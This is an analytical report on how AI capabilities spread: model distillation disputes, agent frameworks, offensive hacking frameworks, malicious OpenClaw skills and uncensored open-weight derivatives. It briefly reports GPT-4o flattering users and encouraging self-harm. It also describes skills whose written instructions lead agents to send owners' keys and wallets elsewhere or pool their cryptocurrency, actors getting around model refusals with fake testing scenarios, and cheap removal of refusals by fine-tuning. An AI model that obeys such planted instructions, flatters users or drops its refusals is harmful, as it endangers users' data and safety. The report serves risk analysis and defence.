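Anthropic also says that distilling a model's general reasoning can improve the new model's dangerous biological and cyber skills, even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. The claim comes from Anthropic's internal research, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. If the claim is right, blocking questions about weapons and hacking would not be enough to stop those skills from spreading.

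### The dispute over the GLM models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's answers on a large scale, but did not accuse Z.ai. In June, the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought heavy distillation from Claude was very likely, because GLM-5.2 often identified itself as Claude and wrote in Claude's style (*GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*). This is fair evidence that GLM-5.2 learned from text written by Claude, but much weaker evidence of a deliberate campaign, because the web is full of such text.

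In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year. Anthropic attributed to Z.ai more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer, over 17 days in June and July. In one ten-day period, Z.ai allegedly rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts, and 770,609 exchanges passed through a system for collecting and cleaning Claude's reasoning.

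Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated the size of earlier campaigns. At that rate, the alleged 770,609 exchanges would total roughly 8 to 19 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens for one stage of its post-training, so the alleged exchanges would be enough data to make a difference in training. Most of them probably came too late for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June, but in time for GLM-5.3.

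Anthropic also describes a campaign aimed at cyber skills before the release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai allegedly tried Anthropic's Fable first, but Fable's safeguards made the attempts less effective, so its employees switched to two models whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic says they had another US company's top model solve Z.ai's hacking exercises and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

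These details come from Anthropic's account records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Borrowing does go in both directions, and prominent US developers build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). But the ministry mainly argued that distillation is legitimate, which does not settle whether Z.ai used fraudulent accounts to do it.

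The other argument is about what distillation can achieve. In April, the White House said in a memo that models distilled without permission do not match the originals' full performance and only appear to on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, responded with a private test of ten hacking scenarios. The scenarios were based on unpublished flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, the model people had accused Z.ai of distilling it from.

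The test is small, and refusals could have lowered the closed model's score. The frontier models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also both beat the open GLM-5.1. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a distilled model must be worse than its source. GLM-5.1 may still have been distilled, because a student model can learn from several teachers and then improve through its own reinforcement learning. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which once outperformed the larger Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus.

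GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It probably did so without copying that model, since Anthropic restricted access to it and says it has seen no attempts to distil it. Z.ai probably used answers and grades from other closed models, then improved GLM-5.3 considerably more through its own training. The US agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models, while Lambert doubts that it is crucial to their post-training. Nobody has published a measurement that could settle how much distillation matters.

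### Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who obtains a closed model's weights gets the exact model, with no training to pay for and no loss of quality, so the lag could shrink to days. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and copies were circulating on file-sharing networks within about a week of Meta sharing it with approved researchers. However, Anthropic and the US agencies accuse Chinese companies of harvesting answers, not of copying weights. Theft would be the fastest route, but there is little evidence that it has contributed to the current open models.

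### The same capability for less money

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls over time because chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets a better model for the same money.

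A simple formula shows how the two are related. Let performance *P* depend on efficiency *E* multiplied by spending *I*:

P = f(E × I)

If efficiency doubles, a developer can reach the same performance with half the spending, which is the access effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount reaches the performance that twice the spending would have bought before, which is the performance effect. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, the largest investor reaches a dangerous capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, when efficiency has improved again, but by then the largest investor has moved further ahead.

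However, MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, argues that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones because each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement. That matters more for competition between companies than for misuse, since a model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the best ones.

Pilz and colleagues wrote about the cost of training. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights avoids that cost and pays only to run the model. Smaller models also cost less to run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, and it has not updated that estimate. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which uses data from over 5,000 open models, also finds that small models are becoming more capable.

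Lebovic's tests suggest the delay can be much shorter for some cyber skills. Less than three months after Opus 4.6 came out, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, regularly beat it in some of the ten scenarios. The previous generation of small Qwen models couldn't complete the test. Lebovic warns that the small model is not a general replacement for Opus.

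Shrinking a model weakens some abilities more than others. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a set of hard science questions. A distilled version with 7 billion parameters (weights) scored 92.8% in mathematics but only 49.1% on the science questions. Biology help that depends on broad specialist knowledge may therefore be harder to fit into a laptop-sized model than some programming skills.

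### Running the largest models

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, they take up 756 gigabytes, while a top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Mowshowitz quotes a user who compressed GLM-5.2, which is the same size, to half a byte per parameter and ran it on six workstation cards at 30.5 tokens a second. GLM-5.2 averages 43,000 tokens per task on a widely used set of tests, which would take about 23 minutes at that speed. That is tolerable for a single task but slow for someone who wants to make hundreds of attempts.

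Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, uses only 18 billion. This makes a model faster and cheaper to run, but the computer still has to store every parameter, since any may be needed for the next token.

Most users pay a hosting company to run the model instead of running it themselves. Willison found GLM-5.2 available from nine hosting companies through the service OpenRouter. Almost all charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus. GLM-5.2 tends to use more tokens, so the saving per task is smaller than the saving per token, but in AISI's cyber tests it still cost less than half as much as Opus 4.6.

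A lone attacker therefore has to compromise between privacy, capability, speed and price. Running a model at home keeps the prompts private, but a laptop can only run limited models, and a workstation that can run a large one is expensive and slow. Renting a model is fast and cheap, but the hosting company could see the requests and close the account if it checks them. An organised group can buy or rent its own servers, run many copies at once and fine-tune the model for its targets, without showing its prompts to any AI company.

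Skill is another limit. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that many AI-written exploits and malicious programs were still not very good, and that most criminals didn't yet know how to use AI to expand their operations much.

### What could slow the spread

Companies with closed models can make them harder to distil. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. Early results suggested that these and other measures left distillers with 90 to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Someone familiar with Moonshot AI told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed the company's work. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot then began distilling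 models from those two companies. Better protection at some companies has limited effect while another leading company's model is still easy to distil.

Compute restrictions could have a larger effect. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required data centres outside the United States to obtain a licence before supplying Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. If it lost that access entirely, its major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

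Z.ai is less dependent on foreign data centres because it has partly opened its own, which runs on Chinese chips. But it has still missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source partly blamed tougher safeguards against distillation, and one said the new rule could delay the model to early 2027 or later. These forecasts come from a few unnamed people who spoke only days after the rule took effect, so they are better evidence of what the companies fear than of what will happen.

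The rule will probably delay new large base models more than improvements to existing ones. Post-training also takes a lot of compute, but Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only two months, without a new base model. Companies could slow the spread more directly by keeping the weights of future models private. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta kept changing its mind.

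## How agent frameworks turn a model into a working tool

Chip rules and better protection against distillation may delay the next open model, but people can still get more out of the models they have already downloaded by improving the agent framework that runs them. The same model, with unchanged weights, can solve many more security tasks in one framework than in another.

### One cycle of the loop

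Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) shows how the loop works in a defensive job. The security company ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber inside Codex, OpenAI's agent framework, to look for bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library.

The cycle began when Trail of Bits asked the model to find one class of bug that is especially dangerous in compression software, without telling it how to look. The model dropped the obvious plan of reading zlib's source code, which so many people have already reviewed that reading it rarely turns up anything new. It instead built tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones break it.

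To act on a plan, a model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as compiling a file. The framework checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next move. The agent then checks whether the step worked. If it failed, the model reads the error message and tries again, often in a different way. Fuzzing, which searches for inputs that crash a program, suits agents well because a crash is easy to recognise.

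After a few hours, the record of an agent's work is longer than the model can read at once, so the framework saves notes or a summary as memory and gives the model the parts it needs. A framework can also hand part of the job to another agent, which is often the same model with different instructions. One agent might look for flaws while another tries to show that the reported flaws aren't real. Each works from its own short record and passes back only its conclusions.

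Without a framework, a model has to produce its whole answer at once, without seeing what happens when someone tries it. The loop lets the model see the results and correct its mistakes. Ordinary programs handle tasks that models do badly, such as searching thousands of files without missing one, and the framework's developer can write expert advice into the instructions. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* reports on Tarun Koyalwar's research on how agents make decisions during hacking tasks. Koyalwar traced many of their failures to poor execution by models that already had the necessary knowledge, which is the kind of failure a framework can do most to reduce.

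### What retries are worth

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. With one try per step, it finishes the task 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or 11%. If the framework allows up to three tries, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. The model now finishes the task 92% of the time. For *n* steps, a success rate of *p* and up to *k* tries per step, the formula is:

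P(finish) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

The extra tries are cheap, because most steps work the first time. On average, a step takes 1.24 tries.

The calculation optimistically assumes that failures are independent, so a second try is as likely to work as the first, and that the framework detects every failure. Suppose instead that the model cannot do one step in ten and gets the others right 89% of the time. Its success rate on a first try is still 80%, but with three tries per step it finishes the whole task only 34% of the time. If failures are independent but the framework detects only half of them, it finishes 30% of the time.

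Agent frameworks help most when success is easy to check and the model fails more from slips than from missing knowledge. If GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's simulated network attack because it lost track of a long plan, a better framework might fix that, but retries would do little if it lacked the skill for the next step.

The formula also leaves out the risk that a failed attempt will be detected. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times without anyone knowing, but someone inside a company's network may set off an alarm on the second attempt. Frameworks are therefore likely to help more with finding flaws and writing exploits than with complete attacks on defended networks.

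### Measured effects

The effect of a framework is clearest when the score changes but the model stays the same. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% on CyberGym when Z.ai tested it, but the security company NSFOCUS reported 93.63% for the same model inside its own system, which turns the expertise of its attack specialists into step-by-step workflows. That gain is more than twice what GLM-5.3 got from two months of extra post-training. The framework may not account for all 16 points, because NSFOCUS sells security products, CyberGym is public, and the two companies may have set different limits on time and tokens. But test conditions alone are unlikely to explain a gain that large.

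After the announcement of Mythos Preview, Vincenzo Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared several open models with Anthropic's Opus, first in Claude Code and then with a different harness. The open models trailed Opus on the harder material, but a good harness closed most of the gap. Post-training also mattered, as GLM-5.1, which has the same base as GLM-5, matched Opus across the board.

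A framework can narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker model even when both use it, probably because the stronger model has less room to improve. Under the retry formula, with one try per step, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step task 60% of the time, and a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes it 11% of the time. With three tries per step, these rates rise to 99.9% and 92%. The gap would widen again on a harder or longer task.

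Small models seem to depend on a framework even more. SRLabs, a security research company, ran a Qwen model on a Mac laptop, with only about 3 billion parameters active at a time, and had it review a financial app and a voting app. Without human prompting along the way, the model reported about as many problems as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, including some they had missed. SRLabs concluded that a local model could almost match the cloud models, "but only with the right scaffolding". However, reporting as many problems doesn't necessarily mean the model was as accurate, and SRLabs found that local models work best alongside a cloud model. Lebovic's ten hacking scenarios, in which a small Qwen model also did well, compared models, so they don't measure how much any framework added.

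Niels Provos goes further than Iozzo or SRLabs and argues that much of the ability people credit to the newest closed models lies in the harness. Writing for APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes a workflow for finding flaws that he built on IronCurtain, his own open-source framework. Using it with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open model GLM-5.1, he replicated well-publicised discoveries by frontier models, such as the decades-old flaw in OpenBSD, and found new zero-days in widely used software.

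Replicating a discovery is easier than making it, because the researcher already knows which program contains a flaw worth finding. The new zero-days are better evidence. They show that a good framework lets older and open models do real vulnerability research, but not that such a model would find as much as Mythos Preview in the same framework.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret because they change the model and the framework together, so either could explain a difference in scores. *We have Mythos at Home*, by the security company Semgrep, tested models on a common flaw that lets one user reach another user's data, using the same applications, prompt and scoring throughout. GLM-5.2 beat Claude, but Claude ran in Claude Code and other companies' models ran in their own software. Semgrep also ran two frontier models in a custom harness that lists every place where outside requests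 enter an application and sends the model to each one.

Hacktron, another security company, tested how many of 15 flaws in one codebase different models could find. DeepSeek V4 found eight, GLM-5.2 found seven, and Claude Opus 4.8 found six, fewer than an older and cheaper Claude model. Hacktron guessed that Opus's safeguards had interfered, or that the model had found real flaws and then wrongly dismissed them. With so few flaws and only one codebase, a difference of one or two could also be due to chance.

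Almost all this evidence comes from companies that sell security tools or from people who wrote the framework in question. Nearly all of it concerns finding flaws, the task where results are easiest to check and failure matters least. Nobody has measured how much a better framework would help an open model carry out a complete attack on a network.

### Why frameworks spread faster than models

The largest open models are too big for most people's computers, but a framework is ordinary code that anyone can download in moments and run on a laptop, using a model hosted elsewhere. Changing the framework takes programming skill and some patience, but it doesn't require training a model. Most of the work also carries over from one model to the next, as Provos's did, so people can immediately use a new open model in tools they have spent months improving.

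Companies give frameworks away too. Hadrian, a security company in Amsterdam, released its bug-finding agents as OpenHack under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change them. According to Techzine, the release came a week after Hadrian published AI-assisted research that found hundreds of issues within hours in open-source applications, a dozen of which the Dutch government uses.

The best adoption figures are for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 2,151 changes to its code in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026. In March alone, people proposed 16,859 changes. Few AI companies could assign enough people to a product to match that pace, although activity fell by more than half in June.

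ClawHub, the public registry where people share add-ons for OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June, a net gain of about 350 a day. Over the next three weeks, the gain slowed to about 130 a day. By 22 June, the add-ons had been downloaded 62.3 million times, but half of them had 515 or fewer downloads, and the most popular tenth accounted for 47% of the total. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, since one person can install dozens of add-ons and update each one repeatedly.

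These figures measure interest in agents generally. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found hackers experimenting with OpenClaw in practice environments, apparently to make their exploits more reliable. Some had also tried an add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. Such an add-on gives a model specialist knowledge without fine-tuning.

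### From security testing to criminal interest

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Several open-source frameworks now automate parts of this work, and criminals can download them as easily as testers can.

HexStrike AI is the best-documented case. On 3 September 2025, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) described it as a new framework that could direct more than 150 specialised agents. Within hours of its release, people on dark-web forums were discussing how to use it against recently disclosed flaws. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some claimed to have exploited three flaws that Citrix had disclosed in its products the week before, and that they were offering vulnerable systems for sale. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, so the posts show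 interest in the tool but are poor evidence that the attacks succeeded.

State-linked groups later took up HexStrike. According to FIR Risk's *E79*, which summarises a February 2026 Google report, the Chinese group APT31 wrote made-up HexStrike testing scenarios into its prompts to get help from Google's Gemini against specific American targets. In May, Google reported that a suspected Chinese group had used HexStrike and a similar framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group had added a memory system so the agent could keep track of what it had learned about its targets. The May report is much stronger evidence than the forum posts because Google analysed an actual operation, though it describes only the search for weaknesses and not a break-in.

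The Villager framework shows how little a download count can prove. Cyberspike, a Chinese group, published it on 23 July 2025 in the main public library of Python software. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) counted 10,030 downloads by 11 September, an average of about 200 a day. During their investigation they saw only about 200 every three days, so most of the downloads probably came in an early burst. They warned that criminals could adopt Villager widely, as they did Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool.

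They had some reason to be suspicious of Cyberspike, whose earlier product contained a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers. Their claim that Villager was already "in active use" is weaker. It rests on uploads of it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and an upload shows only that somebody had the file.

CyberStrikeAI was running on an attacker's server less than three months after its developer created the public repository on 8 November 2025. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found 21 servers running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026, most of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Amazon had already linked one of those servers to a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, and Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI running there on 30 January. The campaign reached more than 600 devices in 55 countries (The Hacker News, 2026).

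Team Cymru's data shows that the framework was on the attacker's server and that the server contacted FortiGate devices. It can't show which parts of the campaign CyberStrikeAI carried out, or whether it made any of them possible. Beam's *Ed1s0nZ/CyberStrikeAI* recorded that 3,800 people had bookmarked the project and 642 had made their own copies by 22 May. Only seven people had contributed code, so a framework doesn't need many contributors to be useful to attackers.

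### OpenClaw's add-ons

Add-ons spread new abilities quickly, but they also give criminals a way to attack the people who run agents. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts. When a skill's description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the instructions and follows them.

Code in OpenClaw skills runs with the agent's full permissions, according to *SoK* (2026), so it can reach passwords saved in the browser, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to other machines. A malicious skill doesn't need code, because it can contain written instructions for the agent to send this data elsewhere. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills for signs of such powers and found that 58% referred to running commands and 57% to using the network. Most skills need these powers for honest reasons, but 78% of all listings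 had no stars or comments, and so no visible sign that anyone had looked at them.

At first, ClawHub let anyone with an instructions file and an account more than a week old publish a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). In February, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of them used the same trick, a fake set-up requirement that installed a program for stealing data from Macs. By 5 February, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The stolen data included keys for AI services, which would let a thief use closed models through someone else's account.

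Audits since then have reported very different numbers. The table lists Koi's count alongside those from a larger scan cited by *ASTELD* (2026), the academic audit *ClawdPwned*, a study of several registries cited by *SKILLLITE* (2026), and ClawHub's own verdicts from 31 May, which Koc, Rivera and colleagues released as a dataset in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
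|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Larger scan, in *ASTELD* | Over 10,700 | At least 824 | About 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 2% |
| ClawHub's verdicts, in Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Several registries, in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

The fortyfold drop in the share of ClawHub skills found to be malicious between February and May overstates any improvement in safety. Koi examined the registry in the middle of one large campaign, and ClawHub later removed or marked that campaign's skills while thousands of new skills arrived. The audits also count different things. The lowest figure covers only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers had confirmed. ClawHub's figure leaves out 25,504 skills that it rated "suspicious", many of which may be harmless but ask for a lot of access. A dozen accounts can publish over a thousand malicious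 skills, so the share of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

### What the new checks catch

After the February reports, ClawHub began running skills through VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. It also added its own system, ClawScan, which uses a language model to rate each skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on the evidence. ClawHub blocks downloads of those rated malicious. On 1 June, it announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, examines what a skill's instructions tell the agent to do. Koc and colleagues list digital signatures, which would let users verify where a skill came from, as a proposal ClawHub had not yet implemented.

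These checks still missed skills that should have been easy to catch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills available for download. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same fake set-up requirement as the February campaign. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill avoided detection with a file too large for many scanners to process. Another security company had publicly reported it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

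The other two contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The second got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. An antivirus engine finds no malicious code in a skill like this because the harm is in the advice. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

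The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. They see this as a division of labour. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7% of those but 75% of the skills rated suspicious. These figures are consistent with the scanners checking for different problems, but they can't show whether the scanners find those problems, because ClawHub's final ratings came from a language model that had been given the scanners' results.

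Xiong and Zhang tested the scanners against human judgement. Two people with security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. The best scanner, which uses a language model, caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. VirusTotal caught 25%, and a scanner that searches for suspicious patterns in code and text caught 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner flagged. "Needs a closer look" is a much lower bar than "malicious". The sample also came from a pool of only 276 skills, so these rates don't apply to the whole registry. Still, the scanners missed enough that a pass doesn't prove a skill is safe.

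A framework can limit the damage from a bad skill by restricting what the agent can reach. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox, which keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the computer. But ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that the sandbox is off by default and that OpenClaw stores users' passwords and keys unencrypted. The framework's own code has been examined more closely than most of its skills. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious, and that OpenClaw fixed all that needed action. Some of the flaws let agents keep permissions that users had withdrawn.

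Closed developers face the same problem with add-ons. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its marketplace of Claude add-ons to small teams in February and began scanning the add-ons for malicious code in August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan. That plan has a minimum of 20 seats, and Anthropic tells customers on other plans to read the code themselves.

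## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

ClawHub can delete a malicious skill when it finds one, and OpenClaw can repair its framework in the next update, but a developer can't delete or repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

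### Which safeguards survive

Monitoring, account bans and filters on the developer's server don't apply to downloaded copies. A developer can publish a filter with the model, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the basic difficulties of managing open models.

Copies of a model keep its refusals, but these are easy to remove because post-training mostly teaches a model when to decline and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. People do this by training the model a little further or by editing the weights directly. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. Another team needed 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with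 nearly every request it had refused.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and method, and graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit excluded models that agree to everything but are too damaged to be much help. All 21 models scored above 0.74, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

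Refusals can also disappear by accident. Hossain and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records may end up with a less cautious model.

Missing knowledge is a different kind of protection from refusals, because removing refusals does not reveal what a model never learned. Someone has to train the model on the missing information or supply it with each request, and both take more effort than removing refusals.

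### How many modified copies there are

Modifying models is an ordinary part of open AI development. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones came from which. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Derivatives are also widely downloaded. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with additional pretraining for 16% and compressed models for 4%.

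Only a small fraction of derivatives are made to remove refusals. People usually label these "uncensored", which makes them fairly easy to find. The table compares the count in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* with those in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, and in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

| Study | Period | Uncensored models on Hugging Face | Downloads |
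|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | To September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,182 | Not reported |

The first download figure is the study's average of 15,461 downloads per model multiplied by the number of models. The three counts don't form a trend, because the studies identified uncensored models in different ways. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched for telltale words, including "roleplay", so it probably picked up some models meant for writing fiction. 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort its search results and did not check the sorting against human judgement. The 10a Labs total consists of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of them and 547 merges.

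The growth within 10a Labs' own data is more informative. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. Then someone released a tool that automates removing safeguards, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

These modified models do comply with harmful requests more often. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 harmful requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and evading regulations. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. Partial answers counted as compliance, so the figures measure how often the models gave any help, not how useful that help was.

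Most of these models are also far less capable than the ones that cause the most concern. The most common model size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was about 8 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. All 8,608 models together had only slightly more downloads than one popular small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 38.4 million. One person can also account for many of the downloads, as with OpenClaw's add-ons.

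People have many reasons to want a model without refusals. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve honest or harmful purposes. The most common type was a general chatbot.

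### How quickly copies appear, and why they last

Evidence on how soon the first derivative appears comes from individual cases, such as Unsloth's same-day compression of GLM-5.3. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without refusals followed. One account in 10a Labs' data used the automated tool on 72 model families in 79 days. With such tools available, the delay depends mainly on whether anyone is interested in the model.

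Deleting a modified model usually comes too late, because others have already copied it. On average, people repackage each original uncensored model 2.4 times, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies remain elsewhere. Hugging Face could still slow the spread by acting against the few accounts that do most of the repackaging, though those accounts also compress many ordinary models. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* as breaking its content rules.

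Modified image generators are easy to make and share, and they often add an ability, such as producing pictures of a particular person, instead of only removing a restriction. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 modified models for making deepfakes of people, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Most were on the model-sharing site Civitai. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. Many were meant for making sexual images. The hosting sites' terms appeared to forbid such content, but the researchers found loopholes and weak enforcement.

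This is much stronger evidence of harm than the counts of uncensored language models, because the derivative models are often made specifically to cause harm. However, it doesn't carry over directly to hacking or biology. Someone can make a deepfake with a small image model and a few photographs, while a difficult cyberattack needs a capable model and usually some skill.

### What compression, merging and copying do to safety

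Compression aims to preserve a model's behaviour, so a compressed copy of an uncensored model normally remains uncensored. But compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely changes them slightly, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which this impaired the safety of models that had not been uncensored. A compressed copy therefore needs its own safety test.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. People use it, for example, to give an uncensored model better reasoning without paying for more training. Merging can also weaken safety by accident, because people who merge models usually check whether the result is more capable, not whether it still refuses harmful requests. Merges made up only 4.4% of 10a Labs' dataset. Researchers have not yet tested merging and compression as deliberate attacks on models trained to resist tampering.

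Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parent models. A model card is a developer's description of a model's uses, limits and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is about half as long as its parent's on average, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". They did not check whether the shorter cards kept the safety information, but a card half as long is likely to leave some of it out.

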